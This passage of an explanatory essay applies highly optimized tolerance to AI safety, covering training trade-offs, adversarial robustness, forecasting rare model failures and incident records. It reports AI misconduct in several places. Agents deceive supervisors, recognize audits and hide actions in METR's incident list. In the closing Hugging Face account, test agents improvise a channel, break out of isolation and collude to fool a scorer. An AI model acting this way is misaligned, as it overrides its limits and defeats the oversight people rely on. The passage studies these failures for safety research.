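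The last row shows how much a near-miss record can restore. The record only needs to count the stopped events, because the ratio of small to large events carries most of the information about the exponent. Recording how large each event would have become helps a little more if the sizes are accurate. If they are guesses that are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the estimated number of large events comes out about 70% too high, even if the guesses are right on average. Small events far outnumber large ones, so overestimates move more events into the large range than underestimates take out.

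The calculation from a near-miss record also assumes that small and large events follow a single law, and the fits to fires and blackouts gave little reason to rely on that. If crews stop fires in mild weather while the large ones come from extreme weather, a count of the stopped fires provides much information about mild days and very little about extreme ones. The record should at least note the conditions during each near miss, so that the manager can compare near misses on windy days with large fires on windy days.

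The other limit matters when load also accumulates, because old data no longer describe the system. In Noël and colleagues' network, a manager who moved from the 50% level to the 5% level and kept using the old record would underestimate cascades of 1,000 or more topplings by a factor of about eight. Near-miss counts wouldn't correct this, since they show how often cascades could have started and not how much sand has built up. The manager would have to measure the load itself, such as the share of nodes that are full, the age of the brush or the spare capacity on the lines. Suppression doesn't make these measurements scarcer, because they can be taken without any event happening.

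## Whether training an AI model against common failures weakens it elsewhere

AI developers have much the same job as grid operators and fire chiefs. They record how a model fails in tests and in use, train it until those failures become rare, and release it again. The concepts of highly optimized tolerance apply fairly directly to this work, and they give developers a reason to worry about the failures they haven't recorded.

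| In the model forest | In an AI model |
|---|---|
| Where sparks land | The requests and situations that the model meets in use |
| The designer's forecast | The developer's tests and her record of past failures |
| Firebreaks | Training data, tests and monitoring effort |
| Trees burnt by one fire | Harm done by one failure |
| Yield | Useful work that the model does without causing harm |

Suppose the developer faces four kinds of failure: flattering a user who is wrong, inventing a source, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and deceiving a supervisor while working unattended. If the situations that invite these failures occur in the ratio 100 : 25 : 4 : 1, they behave like the four regions of the earlier example. To minimize average harm, she puts 10/18 of her effort into preventing flattery and 1/18 into preventing deception. A situation that invites deception then does ten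 times as much harm as one that invites flattery.

Of the terms in HOT, harm fits AI training worst. A firebreak limits how much one fire destroys, whereas training mostly lowers the chance that the model fails. This difference doesn't change the best division of effort, because the developer can count the loss as the chance of failure times the harm. But if a model deceives its supervisor half as often, each deception is no less harmful. HOT's explanation of heavy tails therefore applies only to protection that limits damage, such as monitoring that stops a task midway or restrictions on what the model can access. For training, the theory predicts which situations the model will keep handling badly, but not how large the resulting harms will be.

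### What the argument needs

As with fires, HOT predicts that hardening a model against common failures makes rare ones worse only if it draws effort away from preventing the rare ones. But training, unlike building firebreaks, can also do damage without any shift in effort. All training changes the same parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, so fixing one behaviour can disturb another. Damage elsewhere therefore doesn't by itself show that a limited budget was the cause.

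The argument also depends on each kind of failure needing its own protection. Suppose each unit of effort against one kind also counts as a tenth of a unit against each of the other three. With the best division of effort, the loss from deception falls from 18 to 10, although deception now gets no effort of its own, and the average loss falls from 2.49 to 1.93. If all four kinds then become equally likely, the average loss under this division is 5.3, compared with 8.1 without the carry-over. Equal shares would still do better, at 3.1, so a modest carry-over reduces the fragility but does not remove it. Carry-over can also be negative. If each unit of effort undid a tenth of a unit against each of the other kinds, the original HOT shares would leave deception with no protection.

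Finally, the way people use a model has to differ from the tests. Some of the difference arises as people find new uses for it, and some is deliberate. Unlike sparks in a forest, people who want to misuse a model look for its weakest point. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, write that users often find new ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update. In the four-region example, an attacker who knows the HOT design always strikes region 4 and causes a loss of 18. If more than about one strike in ten comes from such an attacker, equal shares lose less on average than the HOT design.

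### Image models hardened against one kind of change

Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image model misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters each training image to fool the model and then trains the model on the altered image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a model can withstand several kinds of change at once. One kind alters every pixel slightly, and another alters a few pixels a lot, with a limit on the total change.

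They first proved that in a simple classification task, a classifier cannot have both kinds of robustness. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with a fixed probability, say 95%. The other features are weak random numbers whose averages are shifted only slightly towards the class. With 10,000 weak features, each with an average shifted by 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these accuracies for two simple classifiers.

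| Classifier | No attack | Every feature shifts by 0.04 | One feature shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Shifting every feature slightly reverses which label the weak features point to but can't change the sign of the strong one. Shifting a single feature by a large amount can flip the strong feature but hardly changes the sum of the 10,000 weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, however complicated, can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks in this task, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer. More training wouldn't help, because the two attacks exploit different features and no feature is safe from both. They caution that real images are much more complex than this task.

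On real images the conflict was milder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary model's accuracy was 95.7%, but it fell to zero when an attacker made either slight changes to every pixel or large changes to a few. Training against the slight changes raised accuracy under that attack to 71.0%, but accuracy was only 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each image. Training against the large changes protected much better against the other attack, with accuracy of 53.4% under slight changes and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Neither kind of training made the model more vulnerable to the other attack, because the ordinary model already had no protection against either.

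A model trained against both attacks reached 61.1%. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two scores that specialized models achieved against their own attack. Training against both lowered the score by about five percentage points, but leaving one out could lower it far more. Models protected against each kind of attack separately were not fully protected against a mixture. One model scored 65.7% against an attacker who could either rotate and shift the picture or alter its pixels, but 56.0% when the attacker could do some of both.

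Tests can also make a model look more robust than it is. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained against three kinds of change looked robust when tested with the search method used in training, but its accuracy was 52% with other search methods. The training had removed the signal that the first search method follows but left much of the weakness in place.

#### When hardening makes another weakness worse

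Image models can also lose robustness they had before. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred CIFAR-10 images but reduced accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for the reason in spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, of which the low-frequency ones change slowly across it, as fog does, and the high-frequency ones change from pixel to pixel, like grain.

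Researchers added noise of fixed strength to images, one frequency at a time, and measured the models' errors. The ordinary model was very sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training, or training on images with random noise, made the model much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. When the researchers confined the noise to a narrow band around the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the models trained by either method. Those models had come to rely more on low frequencies, so noise there hurt them more.

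This resembles Bode's trade-off between frequencies, but no theorem requires it here. Yin and colleagues also tried AutoAugment, which trains a model on a varied mixture of image changes chosen to raise ordinary accuracy. It improved robustness to nearly every corruption in the test set. At least in these experiments, the ordinary model was far from the best possible design, so broader training could improve it against almost every corruption without contradicting HOT.

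A developer can also train against the right category and still fail. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog in the test images. The model became more robust to noise at those frequencies, but its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. Although the noise matched the fog in frequency, it evidently differed in some other way that mattered more.

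Later work supports the pattern but not the idea that it is unavoidable. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which models that favour low frequencies do better under high-frequency noise, and vice versa. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a standard form of adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy and low-frequency robustness, and reported a modified method that was robust at both low and high frequencies. The method's own inventors ran the tests, on CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence for other data, but they do show that the loss at low frequencies is partly a property of the training method.

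### Ten failures in language models

Language models fail in more varied ways than image classifiers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten such failures, including deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions hidden in data. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and improved them over many rounds. The models they trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

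For each failure, the agents tried to raise the target model's score on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Maximizing a geometric mean is the same as maximizing an average logarithm, so this is the risk-averse objective used in the COLD forest, with α close to 0 and equal weight on every benchmark.

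The results depended heavily on the choice of goal and the number of tests. When one team of agents worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. An ordinary average over the three would give the method a score of 20%, while the geometric mean gives it zero. Three more teams each worked on one benchmark for refusing harmful requests. Each team's best method improved results on its own benchmark and on average left the other refusal benchmarks almost unchanged, with one rising slightly and two falling.

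When the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also reduced the failure in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI model tries to provoke it over several turns, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is strong evidence that not every test needs its own fix. Using varied tests of one failure seems to produce a more general improvement than using any one of them.

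But these runs measured only the failure the agents were working on. If a fix for flattery had made the model worse at protecting private information, the score would not have changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further experiments to look for such trade-offs.

#### Fixing ten failures together

In the two larger experiments, twelve agents spent a week on one model, which had 32 billion parameters in the first case and 72 billion in the second. Each submitted version went through 548 adversarial conversations, which another AI model scored for ten kinds of harm. Some of these were on the earlier list, and others, such as harassment and advice about self-harm, were new.

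Trade-offs between the ten kinds of harm were small. About a third of the smaller model's versions (116 of 340) improved on all ten, as did 62% of the larger model's (141 of 227). The check for a statistically significant decline on any of the ten found one only twice in the first experiment and never in the second. The score for help with harmful tasks got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 versions, but most of those declines were too small to distinguish from noise. If training had no effect on a kind of harm, its score would still seem to get worse about half the time by chance.

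The larger losses were in behaviour outside the ten. A model can score well on every kind of harm by refusing to answer, so Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model did. That check accounted for 69 of 73 rejections in the first experiment and contributed to 84 of 90 in the second. Of those 90 versions, 24 had lost ability in grade-school arithmetic, and most of these also refused too much. The table compares the best accepted version of the smaller model with a rejected version that had the highest overall score, and gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that each closed.

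| Kind of harm | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Flattery or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% |

Refusing a harmless request is like leaving a cell bare in the forest model, which reduces yield but stops some fires. Refusals, which have to be limited, therefore seem a better candidate than training data for HOT's scarce resource. For seven of the ten failures in the main experiments, methods that used more data scored no better than those that used less. In a separate test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on about 2,400 examples scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. If refusals are scarce,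 the developer has to choose which harms to use them against. That need to choose may explain the small gain on help with harmful tasks, where refusal is the obvious protection, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Even these experiments don't settle the main concern that HOT raises. The agents trained against the same ten kinds of harm that the audit measured, so good results on all ten are little evidence about an eleventh. Helpfulness and arithmetic, the two things the agents had no reason to improve, suffered until a check protected them. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first way their approach could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. An audit of 548 conversations would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

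They also rejected versions that showed more signs of recognizing the audit, since such a model might behave well only when tested. The judge could rate only signs that appeared in the conversation. They didn't test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, which many models go through before reaching users.

#### Failures that share a cause

The strongest reason to expect fixes to carry over is that failures sometimes share a source. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, cite work showing that models which produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated conversations. If damage spreads this way, repairs might too, and a developer wouldn't need to protect against each kind of failure separately. The same link makes mistakes more harmful. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that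 consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however a question is framed, can reinforce existing misaligned tendencies.

The image studies and the language model experiments were not designed to test HOT, and none of them estimates β, the number that relates protection to loss. To test HOT, a developer would need to know how often each kind of situation arises in use, how much effort went into handling it, and how much harm a failure there does. She would then have to check whether the best-protected failures are the common ones, and whether moving effort between them has the effect the formula predicts.

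### Protection around the model

Developers also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check its answers. Steve Frank, an evolutionary biologist, has argued that system-level protection lets a system's components become less robust. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarize a talk in which he called this the paradox of robustness.

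His engineering example is a set of hard disks whose controller stores every file on more than one disk. When a disk fails, the owner replaces it and the controller restores the data. Suppose two disks hold the same files, each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and a replacement takes one day. The pair loses data about once in 18,000 years, so there is little reason to pay for better disks. If the controller stopped restoring data, the chance of losing both disks within a year would be about 1%. The reliability of the whole system made it reasonable to buy disks that aren't reliable enough to protect the data without the controller's repairs.

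Frank sees the same pattern in animals. Cold-blooded animals need proteins that work over a wide range of temperatures. Warm-blooded animals keep their bodies at a nearly constant temperature, so natural selection favours proteins that take fewer resources but work only within that range. The change is hard to reverse because animals with these proteins can't do without temperature control.

The components weaken because nothing tests them any more. This mechanism differs from HOT's because it can operate even if the designer has moved no resources and every hazard is as likely as before. Unlike a badly placed firebreak, a weakened component also does no harm while the outer protection works.

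Frank compared this with deep neural networks, which often perform well despite having far more parameters than they seem to need. Their performance on new data can keep improving after performance on the training data has levelled off. He suggested that a network gradually shifts from memorizing examples to relying on higher-level representations that organize the details, much as an organism comes to rely on higher-level control. Millhouse and colleagues call the proposals speculative. The comparison is about how networks generalize, so it isn't evidence that safety training decays or that a filter around a language model makes the model inside less safe.

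Such decay is still possible in principle. A developer whose filter catches most harmful answers has less reason to train the model to avoid them, and the decay doesn't show in the record of harmful answers that reach users. But the paradox depends on robust parts taking a lot of resources. In the discussion after his talk, Frank noted that these demands are more pervasive in biology, where every protein has to be made, than in simulated evolution. Training methods can also help prevent decay. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 63% of the proposed methods penalized departures from the original model or mixed in ordinary instruction data to preserve general abilities.

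Testing the parts on their own would show whether they have decayed. Developers could run the model without its filter and compare it with earlier versions. At a finer scale, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, removed groups of parameters from image networks and measured accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Removing some groups lowered accuracy, removing others made no difference, and removing a few raised it. They used one kind of attack and asked a different question from Frank's, but their method could show which parts a network has come to depend on.

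### Governance proposals that draw on complexity

If hardening can hide a weakness, rules that require developers to pass known tests may not protect against it. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should treat AI models and their surroundings as complex systems, which are prone to cascades and rare, very large losses. Many applications now rely on the same few general-purpose models, so a minor defect in one model can appear at once in every application that uses it. In the forest, this would be like removing the firebreaks between plots with different owners.

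They recommend early action on incomplete evidence, rules that adapt to new information, and risk thresholds suited to systems that can fail suddenly. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone knows how bad the disease will be. They also criticize the European Union's AI Act for limiting its definition of systemic risk to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". HOT supports this criticism, since a design that gives no weight to unforeseen hazards does not protect against them.

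HOT is less favourable to rules that adapt quickly. A regulator who responds to each incident by moving inspectors towards that kind of failure could end up like the "hares" that Zhou and colleagues bred, which had adapted only to recent sparks. The regulator can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of effort for failures that haven't happened recently, much as Zhou and colleagues reserved places for their tortoises.

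Kolt and colleagues emphasize properties that emerge without central design. Alderson and Doyle took nearly the opposite view of advanced technology, attributing most of its complexity to layers of control that engineers added on purpose. If AI failures resemble avalanches in a sand pile, inspecting what triggered the last one helps little. A regulator can learn more if they resemble fires in a planned forest, by asking the developer which failures she tested for, how much effort each received and which she left out. AI training has some of both, since developers choose the data and the goals but not each resulting parameter.

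Jin and Lee go further and argue that safety methods should be "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb for things that improve under stress. They think one-time tests against a fixed list of threats promote brittleness, and they want developers to keep exposing models to new, controlled stresses in simulations or small trials after release. They answer three objections. The first is that frequent updates might be enough, and they reply that new weaknesses can appear faster than developers patch old ones. The second is that a fixed level of risk might be acceptable, and they reply that over a long enough period a rare catastrophe becomes nearly certain. The third is that security work calls for caution, and they reply that failures in a controlled trial are recoverable.

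The answer about updates is the most persuasive, and Chen and colleagues' results support it to some extent, because varied tests produced fixes that carried over and single tests didn't. Jin and Lee's claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable is weaker. Their theorem shows that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone could hold mistaken beliefs that lead to a disastrous choice, but not that a given developer holds such beliefs. Continual stress testing, like every forecast in HOT, covers only the stresses that somebody thinks of.

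Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system. Navaie argues that safety researchers should provide better evidence by trying to bound the worst case, instead of reporting averages as most AI research does, and by having outsiders check their claims. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded the sample, which is too small to give more than a rough indication.

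In the four-region example, equal shares minimize the largest loss but raise the average loss by 60% if the forecast is right. That increase would be a serious drawback for a developer who faces mostly accidents, in situations close to her tests. It may be worth accepting for a developer whose model attracts determined attackers, or who knows little about how people will use it.

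## Whether rare AI failures are heavy-tailed, and how they are estimated

A developer choosing between equal protection and protection that follows her forecast needs to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does. Discussions of AI risk often merge the two. Navaie, for example, assumes rather than measures that the risks alignment researchers face are "fat-tailed".

The probability of failure can be heavy-tailed across prompts when the harm per failure is not, and the reverse is also possible. A chat model may be thousands of times more likely to swear in reply to some prompts than to others, yet each case does about the same small harm. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files may do so at a steady rate whatever the request, but the loss can be anything from a draft to a company's archive.

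### What clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so she can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but 10,000 tests aren't enough to establish that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would have a 37% chance of passing the same tests, and would then fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

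The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so showing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses would take about 3 billion clean tests. Aviation has a similar target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate this through flight testing alone. Navaie uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that make such a number meaningful.

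Even the weak bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 variations on each of 100 ideas, they may count for little more than 100 tests, which would give a bound of about 3 in 100.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A pass-or-fail record does not distinguish a query that almost made the model misbehave from one that came nowhere near. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are similar to the near-miss records discussed for fires, except that every query has one, however small. The forecast has five steps.

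1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries in real use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. The developer can sample many answers or, more cheaply, compute the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest marks roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest the level that one in 100 reaches.
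4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, where n is the number of queries in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the chance of exceeding a score falls exponentially as the score rises. The line then implies that −ln p falls as a power of n.

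In the invented example below, the developer has tested 1,000 queries. The first two rows come from her tests and the other three from the line.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Chance that one answer shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

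Between the first two rows, the probability rises a hundredfold while the queries become only ten times rarer. This tail is as heavy as the one Doyle and Carlson found in fire sizes, although it has to thin out because no probability can exceed 1. If the line holds throughout, about nine tenths of all failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000. Only about one in 750 tests that each sampled one answer to 1,000 queries would find a failure, but a million uses would produce at least one failure with a probability of about 75%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where the overall risk could be high even though no single query was likely to elicit the behaviour.

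#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

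The average miss was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If nearly three quarters of the forecasts missed by less than one order, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these larger misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The method also worked for a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 background instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest chance of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. A model may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

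These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A developer with 10,000 tests and a billion expected uses would need to forecast five orders of magnitude beyond it. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They also assumed that the queries a deployed model receives come from the same distribution as the tests. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model.

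### Training a model so that the forecast works

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast tends to be slightly too high when the tail is straight and the test set is representative. The highest score in a sample is, on average, rarer than the method assumes, which makes the line too steep. This may be why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

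The forecast can be far too low when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast also underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tried.

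Under HOT, this error would be common. If the developer has put the least effort into the rarest situations, the model does worst on queries too rare to appear in her test set, and a line fitted to the common queries carries no information about the rare ones.

Because a forecaster can't learn about queries it never sees, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries at random into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's worst scores from the small group, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Without safeguards, this training makes the model more predictable by making it worse. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only training signals that would lower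 a query's risk score.

In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply reduced the risk. Both methods lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simple navigation task with rare traps, the training cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, an earlier attempt had ruined the model's replies, but a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

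The risk score measured only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained versions leaked it in none.

Their largest trained models had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of queries during training, including rare ones. It can make a known rare failure predictable from small tests, but it does not protect against failures that nobody has thought to sample.

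### Borrowing from a less safe model

Developers usually have versions of a model with less safety training, in which the rare failures are common. They can use these versions for importance sampling, where they sample answers from a less safe version and reweight each answer by how likely the safer model is to give it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests of importance sampling in a simpler setting, where the model produces a single word or word fragment. The researchers oversampled inputs that were likely to cause the rare output, then corrected for the oversampling.

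In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri gradually blended a model with 4 billion parameters with a copy that no longer tended to refuse requests. As the blend moved towards the safer original, the logarithm of the rate at which it obeyed a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line. They could therefore measure the rate where it was high and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

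The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than testing the original directly. But that figure is for separating requests that the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never obeyed, and an estimate can rank requests well and still give the wrong rate. Pernice and Aranguri also say that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst query in a large collection will be, while Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a given query succeeds. To estimate the total number of failures, a developer needs both the rate for each query and the spread of rates across queries.

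### How large the harm is

All of these methods count failures, so a failure that embarrasses one user counts as much as one that ruins a company. Suppose a model fails 300,000 times, the number that 10,000 tests without a failure still cannot rule out, and the developer then makes failures ten times rarer. The table gives, for three distributions of harm, the size that only one failure would be expected to exceed, as a multiple of the average failure.

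| Distribution of harm per failure | Largest of 300,000 failures | Largest of 30,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All failures equally harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 13 | 10 |
| Power law, cumulative exponent 1.5 | 1,500 | 320 |

Failures are equally frequent in every row, so the developer couldn't use pass-or-fail tests to determine which row describes her model, however many she ran. She would need records of how much harm each failure did.

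Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes and counted each one. The incidents came from systems that combine a language model with other parts, such as search tools and software that coordinates several steps. The most common mode, at 10.7% of incidents, was a search index that no longer matched the rest of the system. Paul and Nandy didn't compile the sizes of the incidents, and the individual cases they describe have no common unit. One wasted $2,400 of computing over a weekend, another produced nine days of answers based on irrelevant documents, and a third silently dropped 23% of results.

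The closest measure of a failure's size is the time until someone noticed it. Failures in which the system kept running but gave wrong answers went unnoticed for 4.2 days on average, and crashes for 12 minutes. These averages cannot show whether the tail is heavy. Paul and Nandy measured the share of requests that a fault affected, but only for faults they injected into a test system. Giving each component its own resources reduced that share from 78% to 28%, much as a firebreak limits a fire.

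Even a complete list of sizes would have revealed little about the tail, because only part of the 150 incidents would belong to it, too few to distinguish a power law from other curves with Clauset and colleagues' test. The smallest failures are also missing, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents that users noticed or that alerted an engineer on call.

Larger collections have a similar problem. Paul and Nandy mention a collection of 156 high-severity incidents in services that run AI models, and another of 9,705 incidents reported in the media. Journalists are more likely to report large incidents, which makes a tail look heavier than it is. If an incident ten times as large is twice as likely to be reported, a true cumulative exponent of 1.5 appears as 1.2.

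*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, comes closer to grading severity. It scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five incidents involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These scores rank the agent's conduct rather than the damage, so an agent that thoroughly deceives its user about a trivial matter can score higher than one that destroys a database by mistake.

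Official reporting may eventually fill this gap, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes some of the new reporting processes as underdeveloped. It cites a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. To fit a tail, a regulator would also need the loss from each incident in a common unit and a complete count of incidents above a fixed size.

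### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

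Each of the following three explanations fits part of the evidence.

#### A condition that nobody had planned for

In language close to that of HOT, OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that were impossible, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Protection was also weakest in internal tests, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it uses for its public products. When OpenAI later ran the tests with its production instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

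But not all of the conditions were rare. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Agents had left each other notes through the same software in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the improvised channel and decided that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents found a new way to communicate.

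So the forecast was wrong about a hazard that had already appeared several times. That can happen to any design, optimized or not. To support HOT in particular, investigators would have to show that OpenAI had left internal tests lightly protected because it was spending the effort on more common failures, and neither report shows this.

#### A cascade among agents

The spread of the attack looks more like an avalanche. More than 50 agents found the channel within hours of the first message, and once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active there quickly joined in. The first message was an ordinary request for help with an impossible task, so it doesn't explain the size of the attack, which depended on how many agents could reach one another, just as the size of a forest fire depends on how many trees are connected.

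Self-organized criticality needs more than a cascade, however. The sand pile reaches its critical state through slow loading and repeated avalanches, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days. The agents also recruited each other, which grains of sand don't do. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the channel while it was active, and activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended. The improvised channel also resembles a tree growing in a firebreak, since it connected agents whose separation was supposed to limit the damage. A leaking barrier is one of the two weaknesses that Carlson and Doyle predicted for HOT designs, so the spread alone doesn't favour either account.

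#### An ordinary configuration error

Many agents shared one set of login details for an internal software store, the store had security flaws, and the network allowed an indirect route out. Security engineers would recognize all of these problems, and fixing them might have prevented the break-in.

This explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model most responsible for the attack.

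#### Why one case cannot settle it

The three explanations are compatible, and removing any one of the causes might have stopped the attack. Finding out how much each contributed would require repeating the tests with only solvable tasks, with no way for agents to communicate, or with separate login details. OpenAI's comparison with its production setup is one such experiment, but it changed the instructions and the software at the same time.

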